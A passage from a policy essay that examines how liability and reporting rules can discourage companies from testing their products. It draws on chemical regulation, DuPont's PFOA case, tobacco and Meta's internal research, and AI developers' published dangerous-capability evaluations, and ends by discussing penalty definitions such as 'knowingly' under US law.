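| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 0% | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 0% | 76% |
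| Other chemicals, volume unknown | 0% | 82% |

The percentages for complete assessments are rough because the committees examined only 10 to 20 substances of each type. The survey also left out companies' confidential data. Roe and colleagues describe the 78% more cautiously, as chemicals without even "minimal" toxicity information.

In 1997, Roe and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above 1 million pounds a year and that regulators had already singled out for attention. They chose these chemicals because they were more likely than others to have been tested. They checked public sources for six kinds of health test that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, treats as a minimum for screening. The public data fell short of that minimum for 71 of the chemicals. More than 90% had some test for short-term effects such as death,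 but 63% had no cancer test and 53% had no test for effects on reproduction.

The Environmental Defense Fund campaigns for stricter chemical laws, but two manufacturers, Dow and DuPont, checked its work on 17 of their own chemicals and agreed with the overall score for 15. Dow disputed one score because it had private studies of the chemical, and DuPont pointed to a published study that the researchers had missed.

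EPA made its own count in 1998, searching 11 public databases for basic data on 2,863 high-volume chemicals, according to its *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000). It looked for the OECD's basic set of data, which covers six subjects, including short-term poisoning, birth defects, genetic damage and what happens to the chemical in the environment. EPA found a full set for 7% of the chemicals, partial data for about 50% and no data for 43%, or roughly 1,200 chemicals.

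### Studies in company files

These counts covered only public data, and companies had more. In 1998 EPA asked manufacturers to volunteer the missing data and warned that it might order tests on chemicals nobody volunteered for. By July 2004 manufacturers had taken responsibility for 2,222 chemicals. EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* shows that they submitted about 11,600 existing studies, 59% of which had never been public. They proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the gaps and basic questions the program covered, and used existing studies or estimates based on similar chemicals for most of the rest.

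Companies had therefore kept secret some of what appeared to be unknown. Section 8(e) didn't require them to report reassuring or inconclusive studies, so unpublished work doesn't prove that they broke the law. But it shows that many of them tested chemicals without an order, even though they would have had to report a bad result.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks* points out that the voluntary program spared EPA from making the findings that section 4 required, but left the agency with little power over companies that submitted data late or did poor work. In mid-2004, no company had taken responsibility for 330 of the eligible chemicals. The program was still unfinished more than two and a half years after the industry's 2004 deadline.

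### Wagner's argument about proof

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that the courts made the problem worse. A victim suing over a toxic product generally has to produce research showing that the product can cause that kind of illness. For most chemicals, the manufacturer is the only party likely to pay for that research. If it doesn't, the victim usually can't prove the case, and the manufacturer gains what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

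Wagner distinguishes two reasons evidence may be missing. Researchers can't answer some questions, such as exactly how a result in mice applies to people, because poisoning people to find out would be unethical. Other questions remain open only because nobody has run an ordinary test. Courts make victims bear the consequences of both, even though the manufacturer could have answered the second kind of question before selling the product.

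A manufacturer that tests its chemicals may give its opponents evidence they would otherwise lack. Some courts protect companies whose research met the scientific standard of the time, but others don't. Even where that protection exists, a company can't be sure a jury will consider its research good enough. Testing is also expensive. By 1996, a study of whether one chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million.

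This challenges Shavell's finding that strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information. Wagner objects that Shavell assumed victims could get evidence elsewhere. If nobody can prove harm without the company's own test, skipping the test lowers the chance of punishment. In the earlier cost comparison, that lower chance made skipping cheaper even under a flat penalty.

To support her argument, Wagner compared product development with safety research for 43 little-studied chemicals. Patents typically mentioned a chemical 10 to 1,000 times as often as scientists had studied its toxicity. Researchers at universities or research institutions wrote 95% of the 195 human studies whose authors she could trace. These figures are weak evidence that companies avoided research, because a patent can mention a common chemical in passing and a search of published work would miss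 the private studies that companies later gave EPA.

Juries don't always reward ignorance, either. In a Texas case over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, jurors awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, though the evidence that the drug caused birth defects was weak. The judge reduced the punitive damages to $15 million. Several jurors later said in a survey that they had spent more time on the manufacturer's poor research than on any other evidence. Wagner thinks juries in such cases bend the rule on causation to punish companies for failing to test. But these verdicts don't always survive appeal. The Texas Supreme Court overturned this one because the scientific evidence of causation was inadequate.

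Her argument is about diseases that appear years after exposure, and she accepts that victims can prove immediate injuries more easily. An AI-assisted attack would often be obvious at once, though its victims might be unable to trace it to a particular model. Ramakrishnan notes that society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, but outsiders can test a publicly sold model more cheaply than they can run a long cancer study.

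### Making untested products harder to defend

Wagner proposed changing who has to prove causation, depending on how much testing the manufacturer had done before sale.

| Testing by the manufacturer | What happens in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Less than a basic minimum | The court presumes that the product caused the harm, and the manufacturer has to disprove it |
| The basic minimum | The victim has to prove causation, as before |
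| Comprehensive, published tests that indicate a low risk | The manufacturer is immune, even if later research shows that the product is harmful |

A victim of an untested product would still have to show that they were exposed to it and had a serious injury it could plausibly have caused. The manufacturer could win by showing that the product was harmless, even with tests it ran after the lawsuit began. Wagner suggested giving companies five to ten years to prepare, and perhaps capping damages, because the presumption could bankrupt some of them.

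The presumption removes the advantage of having no evidence. Scientific uncertainty would count against a company that skipped the test, even on questions that no test could have answered.

The weak point is the minimum testing requirement, which would probably be one or two short laboratory tests. If one gave a worrying result, the company could stop there, because the victim would again have to prove causation and courts often want studies of human populations. Wagner acknowledges that lawsuits would then provide almost no reason to investigate further, but she accepts this because a more demanding standard would be harder to define clearly and the penalty for missing it would be severe. An AI company could exploit a similar rule by running a cheap biology test and ignoring an alarming score.

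The immunity would also be harder to justify for AI. A chemical's toxicity doesn't change after the test, whereas people keep finding ways to get new abilities out of an existing model. A developer with permanent immunity would have little legal reason to test the model again.

Wagner (2004) later broadened her criticism to regulation, arguing that existing laws fail to require companies to assess the harm they may cause, and then impose more regulation on those that do. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she proposes liability rules that would make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. This proposal builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which would use lawsuits to produce missing research.

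### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont had used PFOA, a chemical involved in making Teflon, at its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, since 1951. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers and their babies and found that PFOA had passed from mother to fetus. Until then, scientists had seen this only in animals. DuPont also tested tap water near the plant. By 1987 it understood that PFOA levels in some homes' water exceeded its own guideline of 1 part per billion, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991.

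DuPont didn't report either finding to EPA. In 1997 the agency used the plant's hazardous waste permit to request "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont's answer left out the 1981 blood tests. EPA learned of them in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while representing local residents in a lawsuit against DuPont. In 2004 Bilott sent EPA blood results for 12 people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with about 5 in the general population.

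EPA brought two complaints against DuPont in 2004. During settlement talks, the company handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which the agency found three more unreported studies, all on rats. EPA eventually alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

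The fine was still small compared with what the law seemed to allow. EPA calculated a maximum of $183.8 million for the 1981 blood tests alone, based on daily fines of $25,000 and later $27,500 for almost 20 years. But it doubted it could win that much. DuPont was prepared to argue that the blood tests merely confirmed the animal studies and didn't establish a substantial risk. The maximum would have fallen to $6.1 million under EPA's penalty policy if a judge had decided that the missing report hadn't directly disrupted the agency's work, or to $16.6 million if the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint.

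### Punishing silence about research

If DuPont had never tested its workers' blood, it couldn't have violated section 8(e) by concealing the results. EPA also used DuPont's own water guideline against it by citing readings above that limit. A company lawyer could conclude from this case that it is safer not to test or set a limit.

The way EPA calculated the maximum fine adds to that concern. EPA counted the days since DuPont had obtained the information, so early research raised the maximum. If DuPont had obtained the blood results in June 1999 instead of June 1981, the maximum for concealing them until March 2001 would have been about $17 million.

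DuPont could have avoided the fine by sending EPA the results in 1981. The agency punished it for withholding them for two decades, while people continued to drink the water. A fine for concealment is justified, and without one, section 8(e) would be close to voluntary. But the law would not have penalized DuPont for choosing never to run the study.

Raising the fine for concealment wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid testing, because a company that reports a hazard may lose sales and face restrictions, while one that never tests keeps selling. The reporting duty in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 left the same incentive in place.

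The lawsuit eventually cost DuPont much more than the EPA fine. In a settlement with residents, DuPont paid for a large health study and agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease an independent panel of scientists linked to it. The panel found probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, and in 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 claims. The panel supplied the proof that Wagner says victims usually lack, but the residents got the study partly because Bilott had found DuPont's own records.

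### America's new testing orders

A 2016 amendment to TSCA lets EPA order tests when it needs the results to review a new chemical, decide which chemicals to examine first, or evaluate a chemical's risks. For these purposes, EPA no longer has to show that the chemical may be dangerous or that many people are exposed. It can also issue an order without the long process of writing a regulation.

The amendments also changed how EPA treats new chemicals. Under the old law, a company could start production after 90 days if EPA did nothing. EPA must now decide on each new chemical. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it has more, so a company with no data can no longer rely on EPA's inaction.

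For chemicals already on sale, however, a company can still wait to test until EPA orders it to. EPA has to explain why it needs each test, and Congress didn't let it use these orders to require a minimum set of data for every chemical. In 2021 EPA announced a plan to test groups of PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA. It issued the first order under the plan in June 2022 and had issued only a handful by the end of 2024.

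Companies can still challenge the orders. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit threw out an order to test whether the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane harms bird reproduction, because EPA hadn't adequately justified it in the public record. The agency no longer has to prove danger before ordering a test, but it still has to do most of the work of choosing the test and justifying it.

### No data, no market in Europe

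The European Union requires companies to supply safety data on their chemicals. Its main chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007, and Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a chemical a year generally has to register it with safety data before selling it. The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 metric tons. For existing chemicals, the EU phased in the duty between 2010 and 2018.

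Under this rule, a company without the required data may not sell the chemical, whether or not it is dangerous. REACH also makes companies that register the same chemical share animal studies and their costs. Otherwise, competitors could use a published result without paying for it, which would be another reason not to test.

By the last main deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 chemicals. Registration doesn't guarantee good data, because the European Chemicals Agency checks whether the paperwork is complete but examines the science in only some of the files. In 2018 it found important safety information missing in about three-quarters of the files it examined closely. The share among all files is probably lower, because the agency tends to choose files that look deficient. By the end of 2023 it had examined about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of those that required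 full data.

Many of the gaps arise because companies may replace a test with an argument that their chemical resembles one already tested. This can spare animals and save money, but a company can also use a weak comparison to avoid an expensive study. It can usually keep selling the chemical while the agency reviews its file and asks for more information. REACH, like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, is therefore better at preventing missing tests than poor ones.

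### Other reasons for the missing data

The gaps in chemical data fit the theory that companies avoid learning what they would have to report, but companies also had other reasons not to test. A cancer study cost millions of dollars, customers rarely knew which products had been tested, and any harm might take decades to appear. A company with no fear of lawsuits or section 8(e) might also have decided not to test.

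Comparing types of chemicals gives stronger evidence about the effect of a duty to test. Makers of drugs and pesticides also had to report bad results, and victims could use those results in court. The National Research Council nevertheless found these products the best tested, and attributed much of the difference to how people used them and how long regulators had required tests. Companies will evidently produce potentially damaging information if they can't sell the product without it. The comparison is imperfect because people take drugs deliberately, which gives makers and customers more reason to care about toxicity.

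The survey's finding on production volume is harder to interpret, because companies tested high-volume and lower-volume chemicals at almost the same rate. If cost were the main obstacle, they should have tested high-volume chemicals more often, since they could spread the expense over more sales. Fear of what a test might reveal could explain the result, because a company has more to lose if its best-selling chemical proves dangerous. But companies would also have had little reason to test at either volume if testing brought them no benefit.

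To measure the effect of section 8(e), researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without the reporting duty, under the same testing rules. None of the major reforms allows that comparison. Congress created the reporting duty and the power to order tests in the same 1976 law, and in 2016 it strengthened the testing power but kept the reporting duty. REACH changed the rules on testing, registration and data sharing at the same time.

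## What companies did when their own research became evidence

The missing data on chemicals could reflect fear of what tests would find or the cost of testing. Lawsuits against tobacco companies and Meta have uncovered internal documents that show more directly why companies stopped research, hid it or continued it. AI developers have a shorter record, but the leading ones run and publish tests that plaintiffs could use against them.

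### Tobacco research moved abroad

In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found in *United States v. Philip Morris*, the US government's fraud case against the cigarette makers, that the companies had an understanding not to do biological research on smoking in their own laboratories. Some quietly broke it. R.J. Reynolds had an animal laboratory, known as the Mouse House, which it shut in 1970. Philip Morris bought a research institute in Cologne, Germany, where it could do work its executives were reluctant to do in the United States.

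A company that avoids research can also keep saying that nobody has proved harm. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco, helped organize the company's campaign to deny the risks of smoking. He later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay", as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

### Meta's studies and the 2021 leak

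Meta, by contrast, did a great deal of research on its own products. For a 2019 study of teenagers, it surveyed 2,503 Instagram users, and one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. After another survey, of 22,410 users, researchers wrote that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". These figures come from a brief that American school districts filed against Meta and other social media companies, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The school districts chose which documents to quote, and what teenagers believed about Instagram doesn't prove that it harmed them.

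Meta's 2019 findings became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to Congress and the press. Meta then released the presentations with added notes, which the school districts say were designed to play down the conclusions. Some of the researchers were angry. The researcher who wrote the teen survey said the notes made it sound "like I was just guessing", and a co-author of the research wrote that the company should stop "throwing your researchers under the bus". A researcher at Meta could reasonably have concluded that an unwelcome finding would hurt both the company and the person who made it.

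### Project Mercury

Surveys couldn't show whether Facebook caused unhappiness or unhappy people used Facebook more. In late 2019, Meta designed an experiment called Project Mercury to find out. The company planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while a comparison group kept using them. It would work with the research firm Nielsen and combine surveys with records of activity on the apps and data from participants' phones. Meta's staff thought the design was much better than that of outside studies.

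In pilot tests in 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. According to the school districts, Meta then halted the project and said internally that news coverage of the company had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, asked whether that bias could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results secret and they leaked.

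Meta has said publicly that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone also said that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", Carrier Management (2025) reported. The underlying documents were not public then, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

The flaw Meta described is real. People in such an experiment know whether they have quit, so someone who has read that Facebook is bad for mental health may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. But researchers run pilots partly to find such problems before the main study. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, then checked whether only those who expected to feel better reported improvement. According to the plaintiffs, it neither continued the study nor published its findings.

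In December 2020, senators asked the company in writing whether it could determine if heavier use of Facebook by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. It answered "No" to both. The plaintiffs call this a lie. Meta could defend the answers as literally true, since the plaintiffs don't describe Mercury as a study of teenage girls, but a senator who read those answers would not have guessed what the pilot had found.

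Meta halted Mercury before the leak and these lawsuits, so neither can have caused the decision, although at least one employee was already thinking about leaks. A simpler explanation is that acting on the result would have been expensive. If people feel better when they stop using Facebook, the obvious remedy is for them to use it less, but Meta earned substantially all of its 2024 revenue from advertising to Facebook and Instagram users. In the earlier cost comparison, a test can't save a company money if mitigation costs more than the expected penalty for not knowing, and for Meta, mitigation could have meant shrinking its main business.

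### Research after the leak

Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher who testified to the Senate, and other current and former employees alleged that Meta responded to Haugen's disclosures by having lawyers screen, and sometimes block, research on children's safety in virtual reality. They also said that Meta advised researchers to consider doing sensitive work under attorney-client privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. Meta said the employees had selected documents to create a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

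Both accounts could be true, because a company can approve 180 studies and still avoid the few questions with the most damaging answers. A count of approved studies doesn't show which proposals lawyers refused, or which studies researchers stopped proposing.

Some of the alleged restrictions came from pressure to grow, not from lawyers. Sattizahn also said that Facebook shut down efforts to detect harm while his team worked on features such as a prayer-hands reaction to posts. He said the explicit reason was that the team had to increase engagement. The school districts allege that Meta blocked tests of safety features that might have slowed its growth, which Meta disputes. A company with these priorities would do too little safety research even if no court could see the results.

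Meta kept studying harm after 2021. According to the school districts, it surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022. In 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, and it surveyed 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries about how much control they had over their use of Facebook and Instagram. In the 12-country survey, nearly 40% of young people reported using Instagram without paying much attention to what they were doing.

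But the leak had made people cautious. The study of 4,000 teenagers began only after what an internal document called "a senior leadership-level legal escalation". Someone involved objected to giving the study a cute acronym because it would sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". The school districts say Meta never disclosed the results of either 2023 study. Meta hadn't volunteered its 2019 results either, so the leak doesn't explain that silence. The leak's effects are easier to see in the lawyers' involvement and in how employees wrote about their work.

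### How the research was used in court

In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a case in which 29 states accuse Meta of misleading the public about its platforms. Meta had denied that the platforms were addictive. It argued, among other things, that these denials weren't knowingly false, because the science was uncertain and the states had no evidence that the speakers knew otherwise.

*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) repeatedly cites Meta's own research. One 2019 presentation described addiction as common on Instagram. That year, employees had also emailed research on problematic use to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who agreed under questioning that Meta knew such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. The states could therefore use the research to argue both that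 Meta's statements were false and that its executives knew it. The judge decided only that a jury should hear the dispute, not that Meta had deceived anyone.

Two juries had already ruled against Meta in March, after plaintiffs' lawyers showed them internal documents. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. In New Mexico, jurors imposed $375 million on Meta in a case about children's safety. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later cited the New Mexico verdict when grading the company. Meta disagreed with both verdicts and said it would appeal the one in New Mexico.

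A company with less research gives its opponents less to quote. In the school districts' brief, the part on what Meta knew about harm is about 12 pages long, compared with seven for TikTok, six for Snap and three for YouTube. This is weak evidence that research increased Meta's exposure, since Meta also runs two of the platforms and suffered the leak. The other companies were still sued, despite their shorter records. The plaintiffs titled the part on Snap "knowledge and willful blindness", so they were prepared to use a lack of investigation against it.

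These cases mostly concern lawsuits and bad publicity, so they can't show how a company would respond to a statute with a higher fine for knowing violations. The New Mexico verdict is the closest example, because the state's consumer law allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation only if it was willful. But the jury imposed that penalty years after Meta made its research decisions. Researchers would have to look at what Meta and similar companies investigate from now on to learn whether such a penalty discourages studies.

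### Which AI developers publish dangerous-capability tests

The Future of Life Institute's index is the latest broad comparison of AI developers. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in their areas of expertise, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. None of the others scored above 1.32.

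Risk assessment is the most relevant area. It covers a company's own dangerous-capability tests, how hard it tries to draw out a model's abilities, trials with human participants, and several kinds of outside scrutiny. The table shows each company's grade in this area and what the institute found about one of its recent models.

| Company and model | Biological and chemical tests | Cyber tests | Grade |
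|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed results | Detailed results | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Detailed results | Detailed results | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Results, partly from a report on an earlier model | Results, partly from a report on an earlier model | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Detailed results | Detailed results | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Benchmark scores, no risk level assigned | Benchmark scores, no risk level assigned | D- |
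| Z.ai, GLM 5 | No details | One public benchmark, not used to assess risk | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |

Risk assessment grades have mostly fallen since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which gave Anthropic and OpenAI a B each. Only Meta's rose, from a D. The grades are judgments and could have fallen because the experts expected more of stronger models. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. That indicator belongs to a different area and doesn't affect the facts in the table.

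A company listed as "None mentioned" may still have run tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Mistral, a French company, has signed the European Code of Practice, for example, under which developers report to the AI Office and not to the public. The Commission also couldn't fine anyone under Article 55 until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

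In the index, the five companies that published results for both kinds of danger are American or American-owned, while the three Chinese companies published almost nothing. If fear of American lawsuits were the main influence on testing, the pattern should be nearly the reverse, with the companies that do the most business in the United States publishing the least. The comparison is rough, because American companies also tend to have more money and more capable models, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarize any assessments they make. China, according to the institute, has no binding national rules that specifically address the risks of frontier AI. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency for liability to suppress testing.

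The fear could still affect particular tests. Reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled comparison of what people can do with and without the model, on the flagship model they examined. Google came closest, citing preliminary results of an outside laboratory trial in its report on an earlier model. The slowness and expense of these trials may fully explain why companies didn't run them, but they are also the tests most likely to produce findings a jury would immediately understand.

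The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. These companies kept testing but promised less about how they would respond to a bad result. Promising less also lowers their risk of fines under SB 53, which punishes broken promises, but their references to competitors suggest that rivalry mattered more than fines.

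### Late and missing safety reports

A company can also test a model and publish the results late, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said the model wasn't a frontier model.

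Neither company mentioned legal risk in its explanation. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if a more capable model has already passed the same tests, because the weaker one is unlikely to add much danger. Google's is less convincing, since people could already use the experimental model. Both companies decided for themselves which releases needed a report.

Outside tests can come late too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators had finished testing a model only after a period of broad use inside the company. If the model had been dangerous to use internally, the evaluators would have found out too late to prevent that use.

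### Why developers publish bad results

Meta disclosed in its report on Muse Spark that, without safeguards, the model reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. The company wrote that it couldn't rule out that releasing the model in that state would substantially contribute to one of the attacks it had considered. It then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model.

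AI developers probably respond differently than Meta did to Project Mercury because fixing the problem loses them less business. A developer can block most requests for help with weapons and lose few customers, so a bad test result gives it a chance to show that it acted responsibly. Mercury's finding suggested that ordinary use of Facebook was harmful. AI developers might behave more like Meta did in 2020 if a test showed harm from something their customers value, such as long personal conversations with a chatbot.

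The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine concerns that kind of use. His family criticizes the rushed tests and alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. OpenAI cites the same tests in its defense, which is good evidence that a test record can be useful in court, though this is only one side's argument. Thorough tests would help OpenAI, but the record will help the family if it shows that the company ignored a problem or cut the testing short.

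The leading developers ran the tests in the index even though no general American law required them. Ramakrishnan may still be right that the threat of lawsuits discourages investigation, because nobody can observe which tests these companies would have run without that threat. No frontier developer has yet had to choose its tests under a penalty scale like the one in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, so developers' current behavior can't show how they would respond to one.

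### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company has less control over what becomes evidence if outsiders can see its research. The institute's reviewers found that, as of mid-2026, almost no developer had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid their outside testers, and others disclosed little about their testers' freedom to publish.

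Anthropic is one of two companies that have since gone further. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

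OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The power to redact matters less if assessors can still say that a test is missing. If managers cancel a follow-up test after a worrying result, an assessor who can see what employees see could notice and publish the cancellation. The company would then find it harder to claim later that nobody suspected anything. An assessor with a narrow scope might never learn of the test. The companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily and could presumably end or narrow them later unless the law required audits.

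Two leading developers let in outsiders who can publish unwelcome findings, which is further evidence that developers don't generally fear their own research. But both companies already had a reputation for testing, and a developer with more to hide has less reason to invite anyone in.

### Keeping danger out of writing

A company can also do the research but avoid writing down what the results mean. Casper and colleagues argue that, unless the law requires documentation, developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress written evidence of danger. They quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design problem, an opposing lawyer may later show even that well-meaning email to a jury.

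Ford's own crash tests became evidence against it in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A Ford Pinto had caught fire after another car struck it from behind. The jury learned that the tests had shown the fuel tank to be vulnerable, and it awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

Legal advice and an old car case don't show how often AI developers suppress evidence, and Casper and colleagues don't cite a developer that did. Suppression would be harder in AI testing than in a conversation between two engineers, because the software records prompts, answers and scores automatically. A company can more easily keep the interpretation of those results out of writing. For example, a biologist who thinks a score is alarming could phone a manager instead of sending an email. The company would still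 have actual knowledge of the danger, but an enforcer would have trouble proving it.

The habit of avoiding written warnings could make models more dangerous as well as harder to regulate. At the imagined Company F, one team knew that the model could help make a pathogen, and another knew that its safeguards were weak. A written warning from either team might have stopped the release. If lawyers had taught both teams not to write one, the company would have left less evidence against itself but made a disaster more likely.

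Casper and colleagues want the law to require developers to document their risk assessments and give regulators unredacted copies. Courts could then compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so sparse records would count against the developer. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues surveyed Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States and found no rule providing for such comparisons.

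## Drafting penalties that do not reward ignorance

A law that makes developers document their risk assessments, as Casper and colleagues propose, helps only if developers carry out those assessments. In the original example, the authorities punished half of all violations, and the penalty was $10 million for a developer that knew of the capability and $100,000 for one that didn't. Under those rules, the developer saved $652,000 by not testing.

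Legislators who want this developer to test have to make up the $0.652 million. A flat $10 million penalty would do that, but a developer whose careful test missed the danger would pay as much as one that never tested. Several existing laws and proposals are meant to avoid that result.

### Knowledge a careful company would have had

American product-safety law deals with the problem by defining "knowingly" broadly. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, a company owes a civil penalty only if it "knowingly" breaks the rules, for instance by failing to report a dangerous defect. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* covers not only what the company actually knew but also what a reasonable person would have known in the circumstances, and what the company could have learned by taking due care "to ascertain the truth of representations", such as complaints.

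The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the Act, applies this idea to late reports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imputed knowledge* (2014), it treats a company as knowing whatever "a reasonably expeditious investigation" of a death or serious injury would have revealed. It also treats the company as having information once an employee who should appreciate its significance receives it. This second rule would count against Company F, where one team knew that the model was dangerous and another knew that its safeguards were weak.

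Since 2021 the maximum penalty has been $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series, according to the Office of Senator Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026), which argues for tougher penalties. Johnson Health Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million, close to that limit, for failing to promptly report a treadmill defect that injured more than 70 people. Because the company settled, the case doesn't show how a court would have applied the definition.

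Suppose an AI law used the same definition for its $10 million tier. A developer that skipped the test would pay $10 million if a court found that due care would have revealed the capability, and $0.1 million otherwise. If k is the chance of that finding, skipping costs $0.01 million + $0.99 million × k on average. Testing still costs $0.662 million, because a developer that tested carefully and missed the danger stays on the lower tier. Testing is cheaper only if k is above about 0.66.

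If courts never made mistakes, k would be 0.8, because the test would have found the capability in 80% of dangerous models. But the enforcer has to prove that the missing test would have found the capability. If it succeeds in only four out of five of those cases, k falls to 0.64, and skipping the test is again cheaper than running it.

The Act's definition also works best when something prompts a company to investigate. A treadmill maker receives complaints from injured customers, but an AI developer gets no such complaints about a model that nobody outside the company has used. A court could still decide that a reasonable frontier developer tests without waiting for a complaint, especially if its rivals have found the danger in similar models, as in Company D's case. Legislators could remove the doubt by stating in the law that due care includes testing.

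Under the Act, if a manufacturer sells products that break a safety rule, each product can count as a separate violation. The same applies to a shop only if it actually knew about the violation or the Commission had warned it. An AI law could usefully copy this distinction and judge a developer by what a proper test would have shown, but judge a company that only resells access to the model by what it actually knew.

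### A risk that managers were aware of

The False Claims Act, under which the government sued Science Applications, defines "knowing" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard (U.S. Code, 2010). The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that definition in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023). The pharmacy operators SuperValu and Safeway had given many customers discounts but reported their higher retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" charges. An appeals court held that the companies couldn't have acted knowingly if their conduct fitted a reasonable reading of that phrase, even if they hadn't believed that reading. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and held that whether they acted knowingly depended on what they actually believed when they submitted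 their claims.

That ruling would help enforce a vague testing rule. A developer might run a test that its own staff considered inadequate, and its lawyers might later find a reasonable reading of "state of the art" that the test satisfied. Under the Court's approach, that reading would not by itself show that the developer had acted innocently.

The Court also described the two lesser states of mind. People are deliberately ignorant if they are aware of a substantial risk that their statements are false and intentionally avoid checking. They show reckless disregard if they are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that their statements are false and make them anyway. Both are easier to prove than willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, which requires belief in a high probability that a fact exists.

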